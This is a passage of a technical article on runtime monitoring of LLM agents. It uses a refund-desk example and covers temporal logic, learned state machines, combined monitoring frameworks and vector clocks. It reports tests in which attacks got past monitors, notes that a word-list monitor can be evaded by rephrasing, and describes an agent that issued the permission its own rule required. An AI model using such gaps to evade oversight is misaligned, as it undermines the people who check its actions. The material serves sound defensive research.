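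A useful machine has to accept some traces that nobody has observed, but accepting too many is called overgeneralisation. The prefix tree accepts only observed sequences, so it would reject a harmless request with one extra log entry.

### Recording more history

One way to exclude the payment after refusal is to have each state record the last two events. The state "refuse, log" then leads only to *close*, and "approve, log" leads only to *pay*. For the two traces above, this machine has ten states and accepts only what the desk recorded.

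Suppose agents sometimes write two log entries, so that the recorded traces also include "request, check, approve, log, log, pay, close" and "request, check, refuse, log, log, close". After the second log entry, a record of two events contains only "log, log", so it again fails to show whether the request was approved or refused. The table compares four machines built from all four traces.

| What each state records | Number of states | Payment after refusal and one log entry | Payment after refusal and two log entries |
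| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last event | 8 | accepts | accepts |
| Last two events | 11 | rejects | accepts |
| Last three events | 14 | rejects | rejects |
| Last event, and whether an approval has occurred | 10 | rejects | rejects |

A machine that records three events would fail on runs with three log entries. With seven event types, a machine needs up to 8 states (1 + 7) to record one event, 57 to record two and 400 to record three. Recording only whether an approval has occurred takes fewer states and works for any number of log entries. But someone has to know that this fact matters, and that knowledge comes from objective 1, not from the traces.

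Cho and colleagues found that a longer history did little to help predict failed runs. Adding one more event slightly lowered average accuracy. This fits their finding that an agent's next action depends mostly on its previous one. However, these averages are weak evidence about rare sequences, such as a payment made after a refusal.

### Results on twelve datasets

Cho and colleagues built machines from 80% of the traces in each of twelve public datasets and tested them on the rest. They measured replay fitness, the share of a trace's events that the machine can follow. The last column of the table shows how well a separate classifier predicted failure, measured as the probability that it gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

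| Dataset | Type of task | Traces | States | Replay fitness | Failure prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.703 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.999 | 0.799 |
| Mind2Web | Websites | 500 | 8 | 1.000 | – |
| WebArena | Websites | 8,337 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.890 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 27 | 0.997 | 0.774 |
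| GUI-Odyssey | Phone apps | 7,735 | 7 | 1.000 | – |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 1.000 | 0.779 |
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| Who&When | Several agents | 184 | 9 | 1.000 | – |

High fitness alone is weak evidence, because a one-state machine that accepts everything also scores 1.000. Cho and colleagues therefore tested sequences that the machines should reject. On the datasets they tested, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real traces with their events shuffled. The machines were worse at detecting a single missing event, such as a skipped approval, and rejected between 61% and 80% of such traces in the three customer-service datasets. Some of the accepted traces were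 harmless, since removing the last event leaves a valid beginning of a run.

There is little evidence on multi-agent systems. Who&When has only 184 traces, all from failed runs, so researchers can't use it to test failure prediction.

Replay fitness did not predict failure, because the machines could follow failed runs just as completely as successful ones. Yet on SWE-agent, a machine built only from failed runs had 60 transitions, while one built only from successful runs had 16. The classifier used other information about each state, including how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were, how many errors occurred there, and how improbable its transitions were. In a separate comparison on SWE-agent, information organised by state scored 0.813. Statistics about the sequence of events, without any state machine or message content, scored 0.793, so most of the predictive power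 doesn't require the machine.

Cho and colleagues also simulated early stopping by replaying recorded runs. Their monitor raised an alarm when an agent repeated itself too much and had visited a minimum number of different states. On SWE-agent, the alarm came 32% of the way through a run on average and caught 95.5% of failures. Of the flagged runs, 85.9% failed, but so did 84.3% of all runs, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise. The monitor's precision was slightly below the overall failure rate on the retail dataset and 1.27 times the overall failure rate on the airline dataset. A stricter threshold on SWE-agent produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

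### The claim that the machine is minimal

*Automata from Agent Traces* describes the machine as "provably minimal" in its ICML abstract. A 2026 web article with the same title bases this claim on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which merging all states with the same possible continuations produces the smallest deterministic machine for a given set of sequences.

The published algorithm uses a different criterion and merges states that have the same last event. Cho and colleagues state in an appendix to the full paper that the result is not the minimal machine for the observed sequences. It also isn't always minimal for the larger set of sequences it accepts. In the eight-state refund machine, *approve* and *refuse* have identical continuations, so merging them gives a seven-state machine that accepts the same sequences.

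The full paper proves that the machine has exactly one more state than there are event types, and that the same traces always produce the same machine. In practice, Alergia, an older algorithm that uses statistical tests to decide which states to merge, produced one to six times as many states. But a smaller machine isn't necessarily better for monitoring, because the seven-state version no longer distinguishes an approved request from a refused one.

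### Usual behaviour is not permitted behaviour

A learned machine describes what agents usually do. The shop's objectives describe what they may do, and the two can differ in either direction.

The trace *request, check, approve, pay, log, close* satisfies objective 1, but the eight-state machine rejects it because *pay* never comes directly after *approve* in the recorded runs. A monitor that treated every unknown transition as a violation would raise a false alarm whenever the paying agent sent the money before writing its note.

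The opposite error is more serious. If the desk has paid without approval in two recorded runs, step 3 keeps the transitions involved, and the machine accepts the next such payment as normal. Cho and colleagues learn their state machines from both failed and successful runs. Most SWE-agent runs failed, so its usual behaviour is largely that of failing agents.

More recorded runs of the same kind can't establish which behavior is permitted. They reinforce frequent violations in the learned machine, and they may still lack some permitted sequences. A learned machine can therefore be used to flag a run as unusual, but identifying a violation requires a property that someone has written from the objective.

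Engineers can still use the learned machine to check a design. Comparing it with their own transition table may reveal routes that nobody planned, such as approved requests that the desk closes without paying. They should first group events by request number, for the same reason that each request needs its own copy of a monitor.

### When prompts, tools or models change

A state machine written by a designer still applies after the system changes, but it may no longer cover everything the system does. Suppose the shop gives its agents a tool for issuing store credit and makes it available in every state. The desk could then compensate a customer without entering *paying*, and the harness would not detect a problem. A new prompt can also change what an agent does in a state without changing the state's name. A failure is easier to notice when a new model attempts a forbidden transition, because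 the harness blocks it and the request gets stuck. Lei and colleagues designed MarkovSim so that users can swap the model, but they tested it only with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A machine with conditions in ordinary language can change its behaviour even if nobody edits it, because a new verifier model may interpret the same condition differently. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for running the agents, but kept GPT-4o as the designer. Three of the five machine-learning tasks then scored zero, whereas none had before. It is unclear from this result whether the agents or their verifiers were responsible. Designing a machine for the software tasks took only about 5,400 tokens, compared with 42,400 for running the system. But a newly generated machine may have different states, and a monitor rule that refers to *approved* will stop working if that state no longer exists.

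A learned machine becomes outdated when the behaviour it describes changes. If the shop renames its payment tool, every payment becomes an unknown event and raises an alarm, which makes the problem obvious. A prompt change is harder to notice if it affects how often agents take each route but adds no new transitions.

Cho and colleagues did test changes of model. On tau2-bench, a single machine could follow the traces of four models from 2025 perfectly, but it had been built from traces of all four. When they built the machine from one model's traces and tested it on another's, the average fitness was between 0.962 and 0.990. Even a fitness of 0.95 could mean one unknown transition in every run of 20 events, which would be far too many for a monitor that raises an alarm for each one. The average score for failure prediction fell more, from 0.877 to 0.786, when they applied the classifier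 to another model. The tools and tasks stayed the same in these tests, so the results don't show what happens when an operator changes them.

After a change, the engineers need new traces. Cho and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough to observe every transition at least once with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ (1 / p) × ln(r / δ)

Here *r* is the number of transitions, and *p* is the probability that the rarest one appears in a trace. The formula assumes the runs are independent and come from an unchanged system. The eight-state refund machine has nine transitions. If the rarest appears in 1% of requests and the shop wants 95% confidence, it needs 100 × ln(9 / 0.05), or about 520 requests. The true number is somewhat higher, because step 3 can delete a transition that occurred only once.

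Building the machine takes well under a second, so the delay comes from waiting for those requests. The engineers should store the versions of the prompts, tools and models with each learned machine, so they know when it is outdated. Until they have enough new traces, the desk must rely on transitions the harness enforces and on rules written from the objectives.

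## Write objectives as properties and turn them into monitors

Before a program can check one of the shop's objectives, someone has to rewrite it as a property, a rule with an exact meaning on every trace. Writing the rule in a temporal logic makes it unambiguous, but it may still not be what the shop intended.

### Objective 1 in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying programs, describes a single sequence of events. Its formulas combine propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) and operators for the order of events. At the refund desk, the proposition *pay* is true at an event if that event is a payment, and the other propositions work the same way.

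| Formula | Meaning at a given event |
| --- | --- |
| X close | The next event is *close* |
| F close | This event or a later one is *close* ("eventually") |
| G ¬pay | Neither this event nor any later one is *pay* ("always not") |
| ¬pay U approve | An *approve* event comes, and no *pay* event comes before it ("until") |
| ¬pay W approve | The same, except that *approve* may never come, in which case *pay* never comes either ("weak until") |

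For a single request, objective 1 becomes

¬pay W approve

The ordinary "until" operator would be too strict. It requires an approval to come at some point, so every request that the checking agent rightly refuses would break the rule.

The monitor follows from an equivalence. The formula is true at an event if the event is an approval, or if the event is not a payment and the formula is true again at the next event:

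¬pay W approve ≡ approve ∨ (¬pay ∧ X(¬pay W approve))

Each event settles everything except the part after X. An *approve* event makes the whole formula true, and a *pay* event makes it false. Any other event leaves ¬pay W approve as the requirement on the rest of the trace. Only three formulas can therefore remain, and they correspond to the monitor's states *waiting*, *cleared* and *broken*. The table shows the correct trace and the faulty one, and neither verdict changes after the fourth event.

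| Correct trace | What remains | Verdict | Faulty trace | What remains | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| request | ¬pay W approve | undecided | request | ¬pay W approve | undecided |
| check | ¬pay W approve | undecided | check | ¬pay W approve | undecided |
| approve | true | holds | pay | false | violated |
| pay | true | holds | approve | false | violated |

This technique is called formula progression. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) proves it sound, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

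Progression depends on recognising when the remaining formula can no longer be satisfied. An engineer might write "no payments" as G(¬pay ∨ F false), which means the same as G ¬pay because F false can never be true. But after a payment, a program that simplifies only the connectives is left with F false, which it carries forward forever without reporting a violation. The construction described below avoids this problem because its result depends on what a formula means, not how it is written.

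### Three verdicts for an unfinished trace

LTL formulas are true or false of infinite sequences, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define three possible verdicts for a finite trace *u* and a formula φ:

- *holds*, if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ
- *violated*, if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ
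- *undecided*, if some continuations satisfy φ and others don't

Under the three-valued definition, the monitor gives a final verdict at the first event that makes the outcome certain. With only two verdicts, it would have to call a request with neither an approval nor a payment correct or faulty, and a later event could overturn that verdict. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) also uses the three-valued definition for its monitors.

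The definition covers every possible continuation, including those the desk could never produce. If the checking agent refuses a request and the desk closes it, the verdict on objective 1 is still *undecided*, because a payment could follow in principle. This is useful if the paying agent might act on a stale message, but the shop has to keep a copy of the monitor for each refused request until some other mechanism rules out a payment.

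### From formula to automaton to monitor

Bauer and colleagues' construction works for any LTL formula. For objective 1, it goes as follows:

1. Take the formula and its negation. The negation means that a payment comes before any approval.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads infinite sequences. It accepts a sequence if it can pass through one of its accepting states infinitely often. The automaton for objective 1 stays in its starting state until an approval moves it to a second state, where it accepts anything. It has no transition for a payment in the starting state. The automaton for the negation is the mirror image, with the roles of *approve* and *pay* exchanged.
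3. For each state, check whether the automaton could still accept some infinite sequence from there. Mark the states that pass. In this example, all of them do.
4. Treat the marked states as the accepting states of an automaton for finite traces, and make that automaton deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one state.
5. Run the two automata side by side. If the automaton for the formula has no marked state left, the verdict is *violated*. If the automaton for the negation has none left, the verdict is *holds*. Otherwise it is *undecided*.
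6. Merge states that lead to the same verdicts whatever follows.

The result is again the three-state monitor. Bauer and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. Combining the two automata gave four states, and merging reduced them to three. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

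Step 3 checks whether an automaton could still accept, not whether it will, so it produces identical monitors for ¬pay U approve and ¬pay W approve. An engineer who chose the wrong operator for objective 1 could not detect the mistake from the verdicts.

*Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, a tutorial for the Spot software library, describes a similar effect. One of its formulas requires that, after someone presses a button, a red light stays on until a green light comes on. The monitor reports nothing if the red light stays on forever, because it checks the formula with a weak until, which does not require the green light to ever come on. Spot builds an automaton for the formula but not for its negation. Its monitor reports a violation when it has no possible transition, and it never reports that a property holds.

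### Safety, liveness and monitorability

Whether a monitor can ever reach a final verdict depends on the property. A *bad prefix* is a finite trace that no continuation can repair, and a *good prefix* is one that no continuation can spoil. These terms allow exact definitions of several classes of property:

- A **safety** property is one where every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix. If something goes wrong, it does so at an identifiable event.
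- A **co-safety** property is one where every infinite trace that satisfies it has a good prefix.
- A **liveness** property is one where every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it, so it has no bad prefixes.
- A **monitorable** property, in Bauer and colleagues' sense, is one where a final verdict always remains possible until the monitor has given one.

The table applies these definitions to five rules. F≤20 means "within the next 20 events".

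| Property | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it report that the property holds? | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G ¬pay | yes | no | safety |
| ¬pay W approve | yes | yes, after an approval | safety |
| F close | no | yes | liveness and co-safety |
| F≤20 close | yes | yes | safety and co-safety |
| G(request → F close) | no | no | liveness, not monitorable |

The last formula means that the desk eventually closes every request. After any finite trace, the formula can still turn out true or false. It is true if the desk closes all its open requests and then only writes log entries, and false if a new request arrives and the desk writes log entries forever without closing it. The verdict is therefore always *undecided*, and the construction produces a monitor with a single state.

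If request A has its own copy of the monitor to check F close, that copy can at least report *holds* when the desk closes the request. But the desk may still fail to close the next request, however many it has closed.

Spot's tutorial defines monitorable properties as safety properties, whereas Bauer and colleagues use a different definition and prove that their class is larger than safety and co-safety combined. Suppose the shop combines objective 1 with eventual closure, as (¬pay W approve) ∧ F close. This is not a safety property, because a request that stays open forever violates it but has no bad prefix. It is not a co-safety property either, because a payment after refusal and closure could still violate it. Bauer and colleagues would still call it monitorable, because a final verdict always remains possible. But their definition does not guarantee that a monitor will catch every violation,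 since the verdict stays *undecided* if the desk forgets the request.

### What a 20-event deadline repairs

Objective 2 replaces "eventually" with a limit:

G(request → F≤20 close)

F≤20 adds no expressive power, because an engineer could write it out with 20 nested uses of X. For one request, the monitor is a counter that starts at 0 when the request arrives and goes up by one at each later event. A *close* event within the next 20 events leads to *holds*. If none of them is a *close* event, the 20th leads to *violated*. The monitor has 22 states: 20 undecided states (0 to 19), *holds* and *violated*.

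The shop still has to decide which events count. If the monitor counts only events that carry the request's number, a forgotten request produces no events, so the counter stops and the monitor never reports it. If the monitor counts every event at the desk, a forgotten request reaches its limit, but on a busy day 20 events may pass before the checking agent has opened the receipt. A deadline in hours avoids both problems if the monitor also receives clock signals when nothing else happens. Bauer and colleagues extend the three verdicts to a timed version of LTL for such rules.

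How the desk records events also affects the deadline. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* warns that one tool call often makes several facts true at once. If the log lists these facts as successive events, every count changes without any error message. A payment logged as three events would use up three of the 20.

### Splitting "undecided" in two

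For rules with no natural deadline, a verdict of "undecided" is unhelpful. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split this verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false". Their monitor combines the three-valued monitor with a second one that treats the trace as if it ended now. The second monitor evaluates "eventually" as false if the event has not happened, and "always" as true if nothing has violated the rule. Its result is used only while the first monitor is undecided.

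For G(request → F close), the verdict is "possibly false" while any request is open and "possibly true" when the desk has closed them all. The shop could check this verdict each evening for unfinished cases. The four values also help reveal a wrong choice between weak until (W) and strong until (U). After a refused request, ¬pay W approve is "possibly true", but ¬pay U approve is "possibly false".

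### Rules about what the desk could have done

LTL describes one run at a time, so it cannot express some reasonable requirements. For example, the shop might want consistency, meaning that the desk should never be able to approve a request in one run and refuse the same request in the same circumstances in another. No single run can violate this, because each run contains only one decision.

*If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb) studies monitors that collect traces from several runs of one system. If the shop submits the same letter to two identical copies of the desk, and one run ends in approval and the other in refusal, the two traces together prove a violation.

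Whether two runs are enough depends on the rule's exact wording. They are enough if the rule concerns the desk at the moment the letter arrives, because both runs start from the same state. They aren't enough if it concerns the checking agent after it has read the receipt, because the agent may by then have written different notes in the two runs, and the decisions may have come from different states. Achilleos and colleagues show that rules of the second kind require assuming that the earlier steps are deterministic, which is hard to justify for a language model.

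### Choosing a language for each rule

Properties can also be written in languages other than LTL with future operators. The table gives a refund rule written in each of four alternatives. The operator O ("once") means "at this event or an earlier one".

| Language | Refund rule | What it adds | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past-time LTL | pay → O approve | A definite answer at every event | No direct way to require a future event |
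| Finite-trace LTL | F close, checked on the record of a finished case | A definite answer when the trace is complete | Answers may change if the trace continues |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | For every request *r*: pay(*r*) → approve(*r*) within the past 24 hours | Request numbers, other data and real time | No general way to follow chains of connections of any length |
| Stream languages | The running total of today's refunds stays below 2,000 euros | Counts, sums and other calculations on incoming data | The rule is closer to a program, so its logical meaning is harder to see |

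If the desk holds each payment for a decision, past-time logic suits objective 1 best. Ferrando uses a version with step limits, in which an agent may repair a computer system only if an approval came at most six steps ago and a backup at most three steps ago. The limits count the steps that the monitor receives, so if an engineer filters out some events to save work, an old approval appears more recent than it is. At the refund desk, an approval that expires after ten steps would stay valid for longer if the monitor ignored *log* events.

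In metric first-order logic, one formula with "for every request *r*" covers all requests, so there is no need for a separate formula or monitor copy for each. The multi-aspect paper checks the same recorded runs with MonPoly, a monitor for this logic, and with DejaVu, whose basic language handles data but not time limits. MonPoly reported violations at all six points where the paper's own monitor did. DejaVu reported five and missed an evacuation in which all the permissions were present but the flight left too late, because the rule it was given could not include a time limit.

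The limit on chains of connections matters when a rule concerns where data can travel. Suppose a supplier can see the case file, and an advertiser can see the supplier's system. Whether customer data can reach the advertiser depends on a path of channels, and the paper proves that no single metric first-order formula can check this for networks of every size. An engineer can list the paths in a fixed network, but the list becomes outdated as soon as an agent opens a new channel. The paper therefore expresses its location rules in TeSSLa, a stream language, but tests them with its own code rather than on a stream engine.

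Objective 3 doesn't need such power once the event record contains handovers. If *high* marks an approval with a score above 0.3, past-time logic is sufficient:

(pay ∧ O high) → O handover

### Two frameworks that combine monitors

Since different rules suit different languages, a system may need several monitors at once. Two frameworks proposed in October 2026 combine them for language model agents.

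Ferrando's AgenticRV lets the engineer choose the language for writing monitors. Adapters turn activity in LangGraph and two communication protocols (one for tools, one for messages between agents) into events with a common format. Each monitor receives only the fields it needs, translated into its own input format. The framework then converts each monitor's verdict to *permit*, *reject*, *inconclusive* or *error*, and a policy combines the verdicts. At the refund desk, a past-time monitor could check for an approval while a Python function checks the destination account, and neither would depend on how the other works.

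AgenticRV leaves its users to write the properties and decide which evidence to trust. In Ferrando's main example, the mapping from tool calls to propositions took 57 lines of code, with another 15 for classifying reports and 76 for connecting the monitor. In another test, a LangGraph tool issued approvals and a separate tool server sent reports. With events from both sources, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed the two legitimate ones. With the same formula but events from the tool server alone, the temporal monitor received no approvals and blocked both legitimate reports.

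Ferrando also compared the temporal monitor with a separately written program on all 1,554 traces of up to four events from a six-event alphabet. The two agreed at every step, which is good evidence that the monitor implements its formula correctly on short traces. There is much less evidence about real agents, since the small language model was run only once in each of the four scenarios, though all four runs went as intended. Adding a monitor that returned its answer immediately raised the time for a minimal LangGraph call from 0.22 to 1.33 milliseconds. A real monitor would also need time to evaluate its rule.

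The multi-aspect framework instead divides each rule into three parts, which separate monitors check on the same events. The spatial part covers where objects and data may go, the temporal part covers order and deadlines, and the semantic part covers the content of text. In the paper's main example, an agent planning medical evacuations obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list, and then sends the aircraft across. The free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition, which a protected medical flight may not carry. Detecting this violation requires combining the text, the earlier marking and the aircraft's position.

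The framework uses four verdicts, from best to worst: *satisfied*, *presumably satisfied*, *presumably violated* and *violated*. The overall verdict is the worst one from any monitor. The symbols come from the four-valued logic by Bauer and colleagues, where "presumably" means that later events could overturn the verdict. Here it means that the verdict rests on a heuristic, such as a search for suspicious words. The framework can reuse the symbols because its rules concern only the past and the present. A rule about the future, such as "the casualty must eventually reach a hospital", would introduce both kinds of doubt, and the framework would need a separate scale for each.

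The evacuation tests included nine attacks and nine harmless runs. The table shows how many attacks succeeded. None of the combinations in the table blocked a harmless run.

| Active monitors | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Any single one | 78% |
| Spatial and temporal | 56% |
| Temporal and semantic | 44% |
| Spatial and semantic | 33% |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 11% |
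| All three, also blocking presumed violations | 0% |

Nine attacks are too few to establish a rate, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0 to 29.9% for the last row. With 400 randomly varied runs, the upper limit fell to 1.8%, but those runs came from seven attack patterns that the authors designed against their own rules. The semantic monitor was only a fixed list of words, so an attacker could avoid it by rephrasing. The results support combining monitors for rules that depend on several kinds of evidence, but they don't show how the framework would perform against attackers who know how it works.

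### From ordinary language to a formula

Translating an objective exposes decisions that the ordinary wording leaves open. All of the following satisfy ¬pay W approve, although the shop would probably object to each:

- The desk pays twice after one approval.
- The checking agent approves the request, then changes its decision to a refusal, and the desk pays anyway.
- The checking agent approves 40 euros, and the desk pays 400.
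- The paying agent records the approval itself.

The last case occurred in tests of the multi-aspect framework. An agent could issue the permission that one of its own rules required, and the temporal monitor accepted it. The fix was to record who had issued each permission and ignore those from the agent. At the refund desk, the proposition *approve* should therefore be true only for approvals that the checking agent issued. The shop could address the double payment with a separate rule, G(pay → X G ¬pay), which allows at most one payment per request.

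Objective 3 has two reasonable translations. The past-time formula above requires only that a handover came at some point before the payment. An engineer might instead write G(high → (¬pay W handover)), which requires a handover between the uncertain approval and any payment. If a person looks at the case, the checking agent then approves it with a score of 0.4, and the desk pays, the trace satisfies the first formula but violates the second. The shop's sentence allows either reading, so somebody at the shop has to choose. They also have to decide whether "goes to a person" means that the desk sent the case to someone or that someone made a decision.

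A language model can draft such formulas. For example, NL2TL (2023) translates English requirements into temporal logic. Ferrando notes that people using this kind of tool must still establish which propositions they can trust and check what information the monitor loses. A syntax check could not distinguish between the two translations of objective 3, because both are valid formulas.

Formulas written by people are often unsuitable for monitoring. Bauer and colleagues took 108 formulas labelled as LTL from a well-known collection of specifications and found that 11 were incomplete or belonged to another logic. Of the remaining 97, 43 produced a monitor that could never give a final verdict (a later passage in the article gives 44). Many such formulas work well for model checking, which considers infinite runs, so they are not necessarily mistakes. But an engineer who reuses them for monitoring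 could end up with a program that reports *undecided* forever. The other 54 formulas produced monitors with roughly as many states as the formula had symbols.

These counts do not measure errors of meaning, which are harder to find. The multi-aspect paper describes one such error, in which a rule looked up permissions under the receiving organisation's name in one case and under a broader category in another. The handwritten attacks did not reveal the inconsistency because the relevant attack contained no permission. When the authors generated harmless runs with valid permissions, the monitor refused all 33 affected runs.

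Engineers should therefore test a formula on permitted traces as well as forbidden ones. They can also have a program search for short traces on which two candidate formulas disagree. The desk's seven kinds of event give 2,800 traces of up to four events, which a program can check in moments. For objective 3, a trace of three events is enough to show a disagreement, as long as the search includes *handover* and *high*. The shop's owner can then judge a concrete case without reading any logic.

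### Objectives without a criterion

Some objectives, such as "be helpful", are hard to write as properties in any logic because nobody can specify which traces satisfy them. A customer may find a quick refusal with a clear reason more helpful than a slow approval, and two managers could disagree about whether the same conversation was helpful.

*SoK* finds the same problem in professional fact-checking. None of the 121 works it reviews formally specifies how to turn a public statement into a checkable claim, or how to correct a verdict after publication, although fact-checkers routinely do both. Their professional code avoids part of the problem by regulating the procedure. Four of its five commitments concern matters such as naming sources and correcting errors openly, not whether the verdict is right.

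The shop could likewise replace "be helpful" with rules about conduct. One might be G(refuse → reason), where *reason* is true if the refusal cites one of the shop's refund rules. Another could require the desk to answer a customer's question before closing the case. A monitor can check these rules, but a desk could satisfy them all and still be unhelpful, for example by citing an irrelevant rule in every refusal.

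The evacuation example uses a similar substitution. Misusing a medical marking may amount to the war crime of perfidy, which depends on intent. A monitor can't establish intent, so the framework refuses the flight based only on the marking, the cargo and the position. This works because those facts are enough to justify stopping the aircraft. The shop has no comparable facts for judging helpfulness, so it still needs people to read a sample of the conversations.

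## Follow several agents that act at the same time

The monitors described so far read a single trace, in which every event has a definite place. If the refund desk's three agents run on different machines, no such trace exists. Each machine can order its own events, but the records reach the monitor over a network with different delays, so they can arrive out of order. Timestamps don't fix the order because the machines' clocks disagree. If the checking agent's clock runs two seconds fast, an approval at 14:02:00 is stamped 14:02:02, and a payment made one second later, stamped 14:02:01 by an accurate clock, appears to come before it.

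### Two misleading logs

Suppose the intake agent forwards the customer's letter to both other agents, the checking agent sends its approvals to the paying agent, and the desk also logs when the paying agent reads a message. The log can then mislead the monitor for objective 1 in two ways.

The checking agent approves the request, and the paying agent reads the approval and pays. If the record of the approval is delayed and the monitor receives *pay* before *approve*, it reports a violation, although the desk did everything correctly.

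In a run with an unread approval, the checking agent also approves the request, but the paying agent pays before the approval message arrives, because the customer wrote in a letter that a colleague had already approved the refund. The log contains *approve* before *pay*, so the monitor reports "holds". This run satisfies the literal wording of objective 1, but only by luck. The shop presumably wants the paying agent to receive the approval before it pays.

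### Happened-before

Leslie Lamport introduced a relation in 1978 that orders events without using clock times. Event *e* happened before event *f*, in symbols *e* ≺ *f*, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The same agent performed both, and *e* came first.
- *e* is the sending of a message, and *f* is its receipt.
- There is an event *g* with *e* ≺ *g* and *g* ≺ *f*.

Two different events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The "happened before" relation is therefore a partial order, meaning it leaves some pairs of events unordered.

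In the case of the delayed record, *approve* happened before the paying agent read the approval, and the agent read it before *pay*. So *approve* ≺ *pay*, whatever order the records arrived in. In the case of the unread approval, no chain of messages leads from *approve* to *pay* or back, so the two events are concurrent.

Happened-before means that one event could have influenced another, not that it did. For example, an agent might read an approval but make the payment because of the customer's letter. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, points out that records of individual model and tool calls don't capture how the calls depend on one another. Its recording method therefore stores the dependencies separately from the observed order.

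### Vector clocks

A vector clock lets a program test this relation. Every agent keeps one counter for each agent in the system, all starting at zero, and follows three rules:

1. At each of its own events, it adds one to its own counter.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches all its counters.
3. When it receives a message, it first raises each counter to the attached value if that value is larger, and then applies rule 1.

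An event's counters give the number of each agent's events that happened before it, counting the event itself. Event *e* happened before event *f* exactly when the two lists of counters differ and none of *e*'s counters is greater than the matching counter of *f*.

The table gives the counters in the order intake, checking, paying. The *request* event includes forwarding the letter, *check* includes receiving it, and *approve* includes sending the approval.

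| Agent | Event | Delayed record | Unread approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | request | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Checking | check | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Checking | approve | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Paying | reads the letter | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Paying | reads the approval | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Paying | pay | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 0, 2) |

In the example with the delayed record, no counter in (1, 2, 0) is larger than the matching counter in (1, 2, 3), so the approval happened before the payment. The monitor can also use the counters to detect that a record is missing. When the payment arrives with the value 2 for the checking agent, the monitor holds only one event from that agent, so it should wait for the other before it gives a verdict.

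When the approval is unread, *approve* has the larger second counter and *pay* has the larger third counter, so the events are concurrent. The 0 in the payment's clock means that no information from the checking agent had reached the paying agent.

### Consistent global states

A global state here specifies how many events each agent has completed. It is consistent if, for each event it includes, it also includes every event that happened before that one. A state that includes the receipt of a message but not its sending is inconsistent, and the system can never have been in it.

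Because one record is delayed, the monitor's log at first contains the intake agent's one event, one event from the checking agent and all three from the paying agent, or (1, 1, 3). The payment's clock is (1, 2, 3), which means that two events from the checking agent came before the payment. The state (1, 1, 3) is therefore inconsistent, and the monitor raised the false alarm because it treated that state as real.

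The agents have one, two and three events, so there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations of how many events each has completed. In the run with the delayed record, nine combinations are consistent, and none contains the payment without the approval. In the run with the unread approval, 11 are consistent, and two contain the payment without the approval. The desk may not have passed through either of those two states, but its messages allowed both. The six events of that run could have occurred in six orders, and the payment comes before the approval in three of them.

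The numbers grow quickly when agents work independently. Three agents with three events each and no messages allow

9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680

orders, but only (3 + 1)³ = 64 consistent global states, because each agent has completed zero, one, two or three events. A monitor that explores states instead of orders has much less to do, although the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Messages reduce both figures. If each agent starts only after the previous one has finished and sent it a message, the nine events have one possible order and ten consistent states.

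### Causal Past Logic

The paying agent needs to check the approval before it pays, using only the information that has reached it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a logic for such checks. The logic extends ZipperGen, a Python framework that derives each agent's program from one workflow that a programmer writes for the whole group. Each branch or loop in the workflow is owned by one agent, which decides which way to go using a formula in the logic as the condition.

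The syntax has three levels, for terms, atomic conditions and formulas:

t ::= x | @A.x

α ::= p(t₁, …, tₙ)

φ ::= α | @A(φ) | Yφ | φ₁ S φ₂ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | ¬φ

Here *x* is a variable, *A* an agent and *p* a predicate such as "equals". An event is visible from event *e* if it is *e* itself or happened before *e*. The table gives the meaning of each construct at an event *e* of some agent. The connectives ∧, ∨ and ¬ have their usual meaning.

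| Construct | Meaning at event *e* |
| --- | --- |
| x | The agent's own value of *x* just after *e* |
| @A.x | The value of *x* at the latest visible event of agent *A* |
| p(t₁, …, tₙ) | True if every term has a value and *p* holds for those values |
| @A(φ) | True if *A* has a visible event and φ is true at the latest one |
| Yφ | True if the agent has a previous event and φ was true there ("yesterday") |
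| φ₁ S φ₂ | True if φ₂ was true at *e* or an earlier event of the same agent, and φ₁ has been true at each of that agent's events since ("since") |

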